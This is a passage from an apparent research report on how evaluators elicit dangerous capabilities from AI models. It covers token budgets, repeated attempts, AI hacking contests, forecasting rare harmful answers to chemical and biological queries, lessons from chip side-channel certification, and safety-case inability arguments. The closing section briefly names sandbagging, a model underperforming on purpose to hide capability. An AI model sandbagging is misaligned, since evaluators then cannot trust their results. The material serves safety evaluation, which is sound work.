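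Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much more training compute a model would need to match the benefit of each enhancement. The estimates broadly fit the range of five to twenty times given in the first section, though some were far higher. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers relied on other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate.

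Their survey also shows that enhancements can combine. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text improved performance on mathematics benchmarks as much as increasing training compute by a factor of more than 67. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised that factor to more than 2,000 on two of the benchmarks. A search that tests each enhancement separately would miss these combined gains.

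### More attempts and longer runs

An adversary can spend extra computing time on many separate attempts or on one longer attempt. Separate attempts help because some of them go better by chance. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has solved a task in c out of m recorded runs, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k runs from the m − c failures) / (number of ways to choose k runs from all m)

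With one success in 12 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success is 8% in one attempt and 42% in five. If all 12 runs failed, the formula would give zero for any k up to 12. But by the earlier calculation, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 22%.

More attempts help an adversary only if he can start again. He can attack a copy of a program on his own computer as often as he likes, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues treat such targets as allowing one attempt. Their experiments show that the best configuration depends on the number of attempts. When they trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, longer training improved its single-attempt score on the development exercises, but its solutions became less varied and it did worse when it had many attempts.

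A longer run gives the model time to explore, notice mistakes and recover from them. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Around 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget grew from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so the customer with $5,000 in the earlier invented example could afford roughly 500.

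A low token limit reduces success most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours, at an 80% success rate, and with 50 million they complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. UK AISI has kept the lower limit for some comparisons because without it the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate this measure.

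In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds outside hacking. They ran models far beyond the usual limits on seven benchmarks and counted a curve as level if, at the end of the test, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Had scores levelled off? |
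|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly for older models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | For most models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | For none of six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
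| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | For all six models |
| Short hacking tasks | Up to 50 million | Not compared | For none of ten models |
| The Last Ones (32-step network attack) | Up to 100 million | Not compared | For two of five models |

The gains depend on the size of the usual budget. Evaluators normally allow several million tokens on TerminalBench, which was already close to the new limit. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

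Performance can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview stopped once it had completed most of the attack. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in April, was still improving at 100 million tokens. In an earlier comparison of seven models, UK AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

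McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. The ten runs raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Each mathematics problem needs a long run, so ten short ones may all stop too early. An evaluator whose budget is large enough to find a capability can still miss it by choosing the wrong number of runs.

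Feedback also affects the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9 points when it did not. A novice with an untested laboratory protocol gets no such feedback, so an evaluator who reveals which answers are correct can overestimate what the novice could achieve.

Extra budget does not always help. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget brought almost no improvement for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, even though the model had regularly hit its original limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets improved results on Cybench but not meaningfully on a defensive task in which agents investigated attacks using computer logs. The extra budget often went to more searches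 after the agent had already missed the key piece of evidence.

### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

Long runs are expensive in bulk, so evaluators would like to extrapolate from short ones. Wei and colleagues describe a curve that often fits repeated attempts:

average pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)), with a and b positive

This curve approaches 100% as k grows, so it assumes that the model will eventually solve every task. A curve with a lower ceiling assumes that the model will never solve some tasks. The early data may not show which assumption is right.

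In a hypothetical benchmark, the model has a 50% chance of solving half of the tasks on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving the other half. It scores 26% with one attempt per task, 54% with eight and 57% with 16. With 64 attempts it scores 74%, because it solves more of the hard tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 16 would see the curve flatten and might put the ceiling at about 60%. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the number of attempts until the score stops rising, which would fail here. The evaluator could avoid the mistake by looking at each task separately, since half of them would still show almost no successes after 16 attempts.

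Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses instead of successes. They wanted to predict the most effective of up to 90,000 harmful queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. For each query, they calculated the probability p that the model would give a particular dangerous answer. They could read this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even for an answer too rare to appear in any test. They then converted p to a score:

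ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggests that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it. Suppose the best 1% of queries succeed at least once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the best 0.1% at least once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from −6 to −4, and the line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The best 0.01% should therefore succeed about once in 460 tries, and the best 0.001% about once in 60. A developer who had sampled 1,000 queries without seeing a harmful answer would learn from the line that 100,000 queries might well include one that succeeds about once in 60 tries.

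Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled whole answers from one model, the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

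These forecasts predict what happens when the same model gets more queries of the same kind in the same set-up. Jones and colleagues did not test adversaries who adapt their queries, and they extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand. Their method would not have predicted Astra's jump to 99.9%, because that came from a different harness.

Extrapolating from small budgets is best justified when they already show some measurable progress, the larger budget only adds more of the same, and the evaluator checks the forecast against a few expensive runs. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends applying lower limits to runs after they finish. An evaluator can then, for example, fit a curve to the first 5 million tokens of a 50-million-token run and see whether it predicts the rest. UK AISI is developing methods to forecast from cheaper runs, but still lists this as an open question.

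### People's ingenuity

A search can only test harnesses that someone has thought of. Petrov and Volkov, of the non-profit Palisade Research, tried to get more ideas by opening the search to competitors. In March 2025 they let AI agents enter a hacking contest with about 400 teams, for prizes of $7,500. They had set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half of the 20 challenges, but it solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19 each.

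| Agent | Work on its design | Solved in the first contest | Solved in the harder contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 of 20 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | An existing product with a new prompt | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |

The challenges in the first contest were too easy to separate the agents, so it is weak evidence that a good prompt can match 500 hours of work. In the harder contest a week later, the most carefully built agent solved four times as many challenges as Claude Code. Palisade's agents did badly there largely because about two thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which their software was not built to do. An evaluator with only those agents would have blamed the model for failures that the software caused.

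The contests also can't show how many teams are enough. Only two AI teams entered the harder contest. Palisade invited nine companies that sell AI hacking tools to the first contest, and none accepted, although another company joined on its own initiative. The results therefore don't include what the absent companies could have done.

Scores kept rising in later contests. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that their agent, CAI, captured 41 of 45 flags (hidden strings that prove a break-in) at the Neurogrid contest. The developers reported this result themselves, and the challenges differed from those in March, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better software.

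### Do better models need less help?

Many engineers expect scaffolds to help less as models improve, because stronger models can plan the work, split it into steps and check their answers without the help early scaffolds gave. Some evidence fits this view. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget across separate attempts on all five benchmarks where they tested this. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting answers on two of the benchmarks. The comparison included only six models, so these trends are tentative.

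Running time, by contrast, matters more for newer models. Until late 2025, UK AISI says, many models soon got stuck, so a larger token budget mostly added cost without improving results. The newer models it tested could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Its estimate of the rate of progress in hacking over the past year was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same low limit from year to year will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

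The ARC-AGI-3 results also count against the view that harnesses are becoming less important. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than the choice of model version did. Two years later, one of the strongest models available still gained 37 points from a change of harness. The better harness only preserved the model's own reasoning, which OpenAI says its models learn to rely on in training. As models improve, scaffolds that make up for weak planning may well become unnecessary, while harnesses that discard a model's reasoning reduce its performance more. So evaluators can't assume that a simple set-up will be enough for a strong model.

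### Why a bound needs a date

People go on inventing methods after a developer releases a model. GPT-4o went from 40% to 92% on InterCode-CTF, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, without any change to their weights. The definition of C therefore needs a date t as well as a budget:

C(B, t) = max S(M, c), over all configurations c that an adversary can reach within budget B by date t

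If anyone can download the weights, C can only rise with time, because published methods remain available. C can rise even without new methods if tokens get cheaper. At a tenth of the price, an adversary with the same budget can run an agent for 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. That increase improved performance on UK AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59%. A developer that keeps the weights private can slow this by restricting access, but its customers will still find better prompts and harnesses.

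For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, a lowered threshold like the one in the first section. The 30-point margin in that section's example would have covered a rise as large as Sol's 25 points, but not the 37-point gap between Astra's two harnesses.

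## What can be learned from the security evaluation of chips?

Laboratories that test the security of chips have faced a similar problem since the late 1990s. The chip in a bank card encrypts messages with a secret key. A laboratory tries to extract this key, and if it fails, either the chip is secure or the laboratory attacked it badly. Researchers can measure part of this uncertainty, and certification bodies have a standard way to describe how much effort an attack takes.

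### How a laboratory attacks a chip

AES-128, a common encryption standard, uses 128-bit keys, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try. But a chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the numbers it is processing, and it handles the key in small pieces. *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* (Masure, 2025) explains that an attacker can therefore work out the key one piece at a time. If the attacker can test each byte (eight bits) separately, there are 256 candidates for each of 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total. Researchers call this side-channel analysis because the information comes from power use or radiation instead of from the encrypted messages.

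The equipment is fairly ordinary. In *Towards Easy Leakage Certification*, Durvaux, Standaert and Merino Del Pozo put a small resistor in the supply circuit of a simple chip and sampled the voltage across it 625 million times a second. They took 1,000 recordings, called traces, for each of the 256 possible values of one byte in the calculation, or 256,000 in all.

In a profiled attack, the evaluator starts with a copy of the chip whose key she knows. She can label every trace with the value the chip was processing and train a statistical model to predict that value from the trace. We call this model the predictor, to distinguish it from the AI models in other sections. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes most profiled attacks as supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples.

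She then records traces from the target chip, whose key she doesn't know. Because she knows the messages it encrypted, she can work out the value that each of the 256 candidates for a key byte implies for each trace. For each candidate, she multiplies the probabilities that the predictor assigns to those values, and she picks the candidate with the highest product.

If an evaluator fails to predict a chip's secret key from side-channel leakage, either the signal is noisy enough to protect the key or the predictor is inaccurate, in which case the failure gives a "false sense of security" (Standaert, 2021, *Evaluating and Designing Against Side-Channel Leakage*). Similarly, when an AI model fails a task, the evaluator has to work out whether the model lacks the capability or the elicitation was too weak to reveal it.

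### What the signal contains and what the evaluator gets out of it

Let Y be the secret value and L the trace. Before anyone looks at a trace, the uncertainty about Y is H(Y) bits, which is 8 for a byte whose values are all equally likely. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which one trace reduces this uncertainty for someone who interprets it perfectly:

MI = H(Y) + average of log₂ p(Y | L)

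Here p(Y | L) is the true probability of the secret value given the trace. The evaluator doesn't know p, so she has to use the probabilities m that her predictor gives. What she gets out of the trace is the perceived information:

PI = H(Y) + average of log₂ m(Y | L)

Perceived information and mutual information are both averages over real traces. *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (Masure, Cassiers and colleagues, 2023) restates the basic result that perceived information never exceeds mutual information, and equals it only when the predictor is perfect. Perceived information is therefore a lower bound on mutual information, just as the best score found in a search is a lower bound on an AI model's capability.

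An invented chip shows how far apart the two can be. It hides a secret bit by masking, a common protection in which the chip splits a secret into random shares. It stores a 0 as either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a 1 as either (0, 1) or (1, 0), choosing afresh each time. If power use depends on the number of ones, a secret 0 gives a low or a high reading and a secret 1 gives a medium reading. With some noise, the readings might look like this:

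| Secret bit | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Someone who knows this table can identify the bit from one reading with 80% confidence, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits. But the average reading is the same for both values of the bit. An evaluator who assumes that the bit affects only the average will build a predictor that always gives each value a 50% probability, and her perceived information will be zero even if she takes a million more traces.

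A poor value for perceived information doesn't show that an attack will fail. The value can even be negative when the attack works. Suppose another evaluator has the right pattern but claims 99% confidence where 80% is correct. His perceived information is −0.34 bits. Yet when he combines many traces, he is in effect taking a majority vote, and he finds the secret as quickly as someone with the perfect predictor. On real chips too, predictors with negative perceived information can still recover a key, as Perin, Wu and Picek note in *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*.

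### A limit on every possible attack

Mutual information is useful because it limits attacks that nobody has thought of. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, describe how such measures give an upper bound on the success rate of any possible attack with a given number of measurements. To find an n-bit secret with probability β, an attacker needs

number of traces ≥ f(β) / MI

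f(β) = n − (1 − β) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) + β log₂ β + (1 − β) log₂(1 − β)

For a whole byte and an 80% chance of success, f(β) is 5.68 bits. If each trace reveals at most 0.01 bits, any attack needs at least 568 traces to succeed that often. The limit holds because the attacker has to work from the traces, and no calculation can extract more information about a random key than the traces contain.

The limit can be loose. On the invented chip, it gives a minimum of four traces for finding the secret bit with 99% probability, but the best possible attack needs 13. An attacker may also not need a perfect answer, since he can try several candidate keys. Béguinot, Rioul and colleagues (2025) use mutual information to bound the position of the correct key in the attacker's ranked list.

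Mutual information has a weakness as a measure of danger, because it is an average. A chip that reveals its entire 128-bit key once in a million uses, and nothing the rest of the time, has a mutual information of only 0.000128 bits per use. Maximal leakage, an alternative, measures how much one observation multiplies the chance of guessing the secret, and for this chip it is about 108 bits. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) points out that mutual information can be arbitrarily many times smaller than maximal leakage, but leaves open whether mutual information is too lenient in practice or maximal leakage is too strict.

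### Too few traces or the wrong kind of predictor?

To use this limit, the evaluator needs to know the mutual information, but she has only her own predictor. *How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?* (Durvaux, Standaert and Veyrat-Charvillon, 2013) divides a predictor's possible errors into two kinds. Estimation errors come from having too few traces, and more measurements reduce them. Assumption errors come from choosing a kind of predictor that can't represent how the chip behaves, and they remain however many measurements she takes.

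Their procedure, leakage certification, compares the sizes of these errors. The evaluator repeatedly trains the predictor on part of her traces and tests it on the rest, and the spread of the results shows the estimation error. She also uses the predictor to simulate traces, and checks whether real traces differ from the simulated ones by more than the limited data would explain. If they do, she needs another kind of predictor; otherwise, a better assumption would make no noticeable difference at that number of traces.

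The evaluator who looked only at averages would fail this test. Her simulated readings would have the same pattern for both values of the secret bit, but real medium readings occur four times as often for a 1 as for a 0. With enough traces she would see that her assumption was wrong, but she wouldn't learn from the test what to assume instead.

The original test takes a lot of computation, so *Towards Easy Leakage Certification* compares real and simulated traces one statistic at a time, starting with the average and the variance. On the invented chip, the averages would match but the variances would differ, which would hint at what she had missed.

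Standaert describes two limitations. An evaluator may not have enough traces to reach a conclusion, because estimation errors shrink slowly as traces are added. A failed certification also shows only that the predictor is inadequate, not how much more information a better one would extract.

### Bounding the information from above

In 2019, Olivier Bronchain and colleagues found a way to quantify that. As Masure and colleagues restate it, the evaluator counts how often each reading occurs with each secret value, treats these counts as the true probabilities, and calculates the mutual information they imply. Chance patterns in her sample look like leakage, so her estimate is too high on average, but it falls towards the true mutual information as she adds traces.

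Suppose she takes 20 readings from the invented chip, ten for each value of the bit. For a 0 she sees four low, one medium and five high. For a 1 she sees one low, eight medium and one high. These counts imply 0.398 bits. If she uses the same counts as a predictor and tests it on a very large number of new readings, its perceived information is 0.253 bits. The true value, 0.278, lies between them:

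0.253 (perceived) ≤ 0.278 (true) ≤ 0.398 (from the counts)

The chip evaluator could report, without seeing the true table, that the chip probably leaks between 0.25 and 0.40 bits per trace. No search discussed in earlier sections gives an AI evaluator both a lower and an upper bound like these without strong assumptions.

But the upper bound holds only on average over many samples, and an estimate from a single sample can be too low. Masure and colleagues prove a guarantee for single samples. By their formula, an evaluator with a million traces can be 95% sure that her estimate is within about 0.12 bits of the average, which isn't precise enough if the chip leaks 0.01 bits. The proof also requires every secret value to be equally likely, and it covers only the signal she recorded. An attacker with a better probe would record a different signal, with different mutual information.

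The largest practical problem is the number of traces. If B is the number of distinct readings, Q the number of secret values and N the number of traces, then

average excess of the upper bound ≤ B × Q / N

Suppose an evaluator measures a byte with 256 possible values, using an oscilloscope that distinguishes 256 levels at one moment. The evaluator needs about 6.6 million traces to guarantee an average excess below 0.01 bits. On a masked chip, a single moment may reveal nothing, so the evaluator has to combine at least two. With two, the same guarantee takes about 1.7 billion traces. One public data set that researchers use for practice has 300,000 traces, each with 250,000 moments. The bound would still be valid for these traces, but far too loose to be useful.

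One shortcut is to assume that the readings follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve for each secret value, and calculate the information from the fitted curves. Bronchain and colleagues conjectured that this would give an upper bound on the information the same kind of predictor could extract. Masure and colleagues disproved this by simulating a masked two-bit secret. The method worked when the noise was strong, because the readings were close to bell curves. With less noise, the supposed upper bound converged to a value below the true mutual information, and in some conditions even below the perceived information.

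They proposed a more modest replacement. Instead of asking what any attacker could extract, they ask what the best predictor of a given family could extract, for instance any neural network with a particular structure. They call this the learnable information. A predictor's score on its own training traces is flattering, and its score on new traces is usually a little worse than the family could achieve, so

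perceived information ≤ learnable information ≤ average training information

The training information is the score on the training traces. For the families studied, the two scores approach each other much faster than the older bounds do. An evaluator can therefore see how much she could gain from further measurements, and stop when the gap between the scores is small.

The upper half of this relation assumes that training finds the best fit in the family, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It also doesn't cover other families, so the connection to mutual information is lost, which Masure and colleagues list as a drawback in the slides for their conference talk. If the evaluator of the invented chip considers only predictors based on averages, both scores approach zero as she adds traces, so the gap between them closes and a chip that leaks more than a quarter of a bit per trace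 looks perfectly secure.

Chip designers can make the evaluator's job easier. Standaert explains that doubling a chip's cost by adding noise roughly doubles its security, whereas adding shares reduces the leaked information much faster. In the ideal case, if each share leaks I bits, d shares together leak less than I to the power d. At 0.1 bits per share, two shares leak less than 0.01 bits. Eight shares leak less than one hundred-millionth of a bit, so an attacker needs at least 568 million traces for an 80% chance of recovering a byte. Standaert suggests measuring reduced versions of a design and relying on proofs for the full one. The proofs assume enough noise and shares that leak independently, but physical faults such as glitches can break that independence by recombining the shares.

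### What tuning showed when neural networks became the attackers

Over the past decade, many researchers have used neural networks as predictors and run into the same tuning problems as AI evaluators. Perin and colleagues ran a large random search on four public sets of traces from chips with masked AES. For each version of the traces, they tried 500 random configurations of two kinds of network. The multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, had about 6 million possible configurations. The convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of the trace, had more than a billion.

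The networks were trained on either the whole first round of encryption or a short section chosen because it seemed to contain the leakage. The table shows the share of configurations that identified the correct key byte when the network predicted the full value of a byte.

| Data set | Simple network, chosen section | Simple network, whole round | Convolutional, chosen section | Convolutional, whole round |
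|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD, fixed key | 68.8% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 2.5% |
| ASCAD, random keys | 37.3% | 7.0% | 24.0% | 4.4% |
| CHES CTF | 0.09% | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DPA v4.2 | 71.6% | 0.14% | 2.6% | 0% |

These figures measure *a*, the share of the search space that succeeds, which AI evaluators usually have to guess. On DPA v4.2, the share for simple networks rose from 0.14% to 71.6% when the researchers knew where to look. By the random-search formula, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 2,100 trials at the lower share and three at the higher. The researchers needed the random masks to know where to look. A developer can give these masks to an evaluator, but an ordinary attacker doesn't have them, so the evaluator can learn more from three trials than an outsider can from a thousand.

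On the CHES CTF data set, 11.1% of simple networks succeeded when given the whole round, but only 0.09% did when given a chosen section. Nobody had published the masks for that data set, so the researchers chose the section by looking at which parts of the trace had mattered to earlier successful networks. Expert judgement about where to search can therefore lower the share of networks that succeed as well as raise it.

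The same data set shows that a failed search with one kind of network can be misleading. No convolutional network recovered the target byte from the whole round with 3,000 traces, but the best simple network needed only 13. About 3% of convolutional networks did succeed on a version of the data set in which the researchers had shifted the traces at random, which should have made the attack harder. The best of those had trained on additional shifted copies of the traces, so the original search may have failed because its training data wasn't varied enough.

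For each data set, the best network in at least one setting recovered the target byte with fewer than ten traces, and sometimes with just one. Many of these networks were small. On the ASCAD set with random keys, a network with one hidden layer needed only eight traces, although an earlier team had attacked the same data using a network with more than 50 layers.

In *I Choose You*, Wu, Perin and Picek (2022) built an automatic tuning system based on Bayesian optimisation and noticed that random search also did well. They took this as a sign that the public data sets are relatively easy to break, rather than that random search is a powerful method. Similarly, when a search succeeds on an easy positive control for an AI model, this may show only that the control was easy.

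Perin and colleagues searched over only two training optimisers, Adam and RMSprop, and always trained for 100 passes through the data. *On the Influence of Optimizers in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis* (Perin and Picek, 2021) found that the choice of optimiser significantly affects attacks. Adam and RMSprop worked well but soon overfitted, learning quirks of the training traces that don't carry over to new ones, so they needed short training, small networks and explicit measures against overfitting. Stochastic gradient descent worked well on average, but only with momentum. Adagrad, an older optimiser that takes smaller steps for weights that have already changed a lot, was a strong choice for long training or large networks.

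The best optimiser therefore depends on other settings. An evaluator who compares optimisers on small networks with short training will probably choose Adam. If she keeps it for larger networks, she may blame the network for a failure caused by the optimiser.

### Stating the effort behind an attack

Since results depend so much on tuning, a report should include how much tuning the attacker did. Picek, Heuser and colleagues complain in *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* that researchers rarely say how hard it was to find their hyperparameters. Their framework counts both the labelled traces used for training and the configurations tried. The evaluator sets a standard of success, such as having the correct key byte among the top 20 candidates on average, then looks for the smallest number of training traces that meets it when only a given number of configurations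 can be tried.

In one experiment, simple neural networks were trained on 40,000 traces from the ASCAD set with random keys. An attacker needed about 3,100 traces from the target chip when using the best of five configurations, but only about 1,000 when using the best of 50. A laboratory that stopped after five configurations would have reported that an attack needed about three times as many traces as the longer search found.

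On the other ASCAD set, many networks did better with 35,000 training traces than with 45,000. Picek and colleagues add that an evaluator who always uses every available trace can't tell whether a poor result comes from the chip or from a network that can't use the data, and may overestimate the chip's security.

A report that gives only the number of trials leaves out earlier work by others that the search relied on. Picek and colleagues took their search ranges from earlier successful attacks, so their 50 trials made a stronger search than 50 trials by someone starting from nothing. When they used a network that another team had already tuned carefully, they could meet the standard on the fixed-key set with a single trace from the target, but most of the effort behind that result was the other team's.

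Official certification measures effort more broadly. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, laboratories rate attacks on several factors. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Side-Channel Attacks and Protections* (Cheng, Guilley and Rioul, 2023) lists them as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Picek and colleagues also mention access to open samples, which are copies that the attacker can control and study.

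An attack earns points on each factor, and harder attacks earn more. According to Picek and colleagues, the guidance for smart cards gives no points for time if the attacker can finish profiling within an hour, one point if it takes up to a day, two for up to a week, three for up to a month and five for anything longer. The scheme also distinguishes between identification, which is working out an attack, and exploitation, which is carrying it out on a target. A beginner may be able to repeat in an afternoon an attack that took an expert months to identify.

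In France, according to Masure, the developer designs the chip, an independent laboratory tests its security claims, and the national cybersecurity agency issues the certificate. The rating reflects the attacks known at the time, so developers aim for a margin above the required level, and laboratories have to re-evaluate the chip as attacks improve. Proofs don't have this problem, but Masure notes that they may be too conservative and make a good chip look weaker than it is.

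### What carries over to AI models

Picek and colleagues say their framework can be used in any supervised learning setting. That would include fine-tuning a language model on worked solutions, but they don't discuss tests for dangerous capabilities. The other parallels between chips and AI models are this report's inferences from the chip research.

Effort ratings carry over well to AI evaluation. An evaluator could report how long her team searched, how skilled its members were, what the developer told them, whether they had the weights, and how much compute they used. The distinction between identification and exploitation is especially useful for open-weight models. In the first section's example, a team spent $50,000 on fine-tuning. If the team publishes the new weights, everyone else can use them at almost no cost, so a rating based only on the team's effort would make the model look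 much safer than it is.

In chip evaluation, an effort rating describes an attack that worked. A laboratory that breaks a chip in three weeks shows that the attack takes at most three weeks, but one that fails after three weeks shows only that the attack would probably take longer for people no better than its own staff. Perin and colleagues' results on CHES CTF suggest that a failed attack may be weak evidence that a chip is secure, since changing the network turned a complete failure into a successful attack with 13 traces. An effort rating for a failed AI search should therefore include the kinds of configuration the evaluator tried as well as the hours spent.

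Tests with known answers also carry over to AI, though less well. A chip evaluator can practise on a copy of the target whose key she knows, so she can tell immediately whether her method works. Picek and colleagues warn that even then, a predictor trained on one chip may fit that chip too closely and do worse on another. AI evaluators can practise on password-locked models, but these differ from the target more than a chip differs from its copy, so success rates on them are a rougher guide to how well a method will work on the target.

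The distinction between estimation and assumption errors helps an evaluator decide how to use the rest of a search budget. If scores are still rising with more trials or longer runs, it may be worthwhile to keep increasing them. If scores have levelled off below the danger threshold, she should try a different scaffold, optimiser or training method before she concludes anything about the model. Unlike the chip evaluator, she has no general test for whether her set-up is the wrong kind, because she can't simulate what a model would do under every possible scaffold and compare that with reality.

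The upper bound on information has no established counterpart for AI capabilities. It works for chips because the secret is one of a small, known set of values, the evaluator knows the right answer during measurement, and every attack covered by the bound has to use the same signal. A random key is also unrelated to anything else, so textbooks don't help anyone guess it.

None of this is true of a skill such as planning a network attack. There is no list of all the ways to succeed, and an adversary can bring in manuals, tools and training data that were never in the model. Even a perfect measure of what the weights contain would not put an upper bound on what an adversary could do with the weights and a good library. Excess description length, discussed in an earlier section, also counts bits, in this case to measure how much a model takes from its training data. But it depends on the training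 procedure and gives no upper bound for other procedures.

The newer bounds, which compare scores on training data and new data, look more promising because AI evaluators already have both scores when they fine-tune. But a language model with billions of weights can memorise a few hundred worked solutions, and its training score will then be nearly perfect however well it does on new tasks. The upper bound would be correct but too high to rule anything out. For a much simpler family of changes, such as small adjustments to a few layers, the gap between the two scores might close with a realistic amount of data, but the result would apply only to adversaries who limited themselves to those adjustments.

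Chip designers can also change a chip to make a claim about it easier to support, for example by adding shares. The closest equivalent for AI is perhaps filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But a designer who doubles the number of shares can calculate roughly how much harder the attack becomes, and nobody has a comparable formula for the effect of removing 8% of a training set.

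## What may an evaluator claim after a failed search?

Without an upper bound like the one for chips, a developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to argue for it, usually with an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a claim that the risk from a system is acceptable because the system could not do serious harm even if it tried. The argument does not rely on filters, monitoring or the model's good behaviour, so it should still hold if all of them fail. The paper sketches such an argument but does not claim that the sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

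An inability argument is normally part of a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. A developer who tests a model once, records that it is incapable and never revisits the question has not followed that practice.

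### The steps of an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* lays out an inability argument about hacking as a tree of claims. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, and lists the ways each could be wrong, called defeaters.

The developer first needs a threat model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the model helps someone with no technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in computer security could. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. She also has to argue that she has left out nothing important. For familiar kinds of attack,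 she can study past cases and ask national authorities about methods that are still secret. Nobody can write a test for a wholly new kind of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. But according to the template, the harm could come faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which here are exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The developer needs to know how well people do without the model, so ideally novices and apprentices attempt the exercises using only an internet search. The model is judged safe if it cannot raise a novice's score to an apprentice's. But paid volunteers may try less hard than real attackers, and evaluators under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model does badly on.

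A failed search supports only one claim at the elicitation step, that the model stayed below the threshold in the set-ups the evaluators tried. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, the developer must also claim that they didn't under-elicit it. The template divides this into two claims, that the evaluators searched hard enough and that the model was not sandbagging. To support the first, the developer can offer records of the search, an independent review of the transcripts, audits, and a check of public leaderboards for methods that other people use on similar models.

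Each kind of evidence has a gap. Some people keep their best methods off the leaderboards, and a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to use as training data. Fine-tuning can fail to reveal a capability when the model can't learn the demonstrated method but could succeed with a strategy that nobody thought of. The template also assumes, without offering evidence, that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation.

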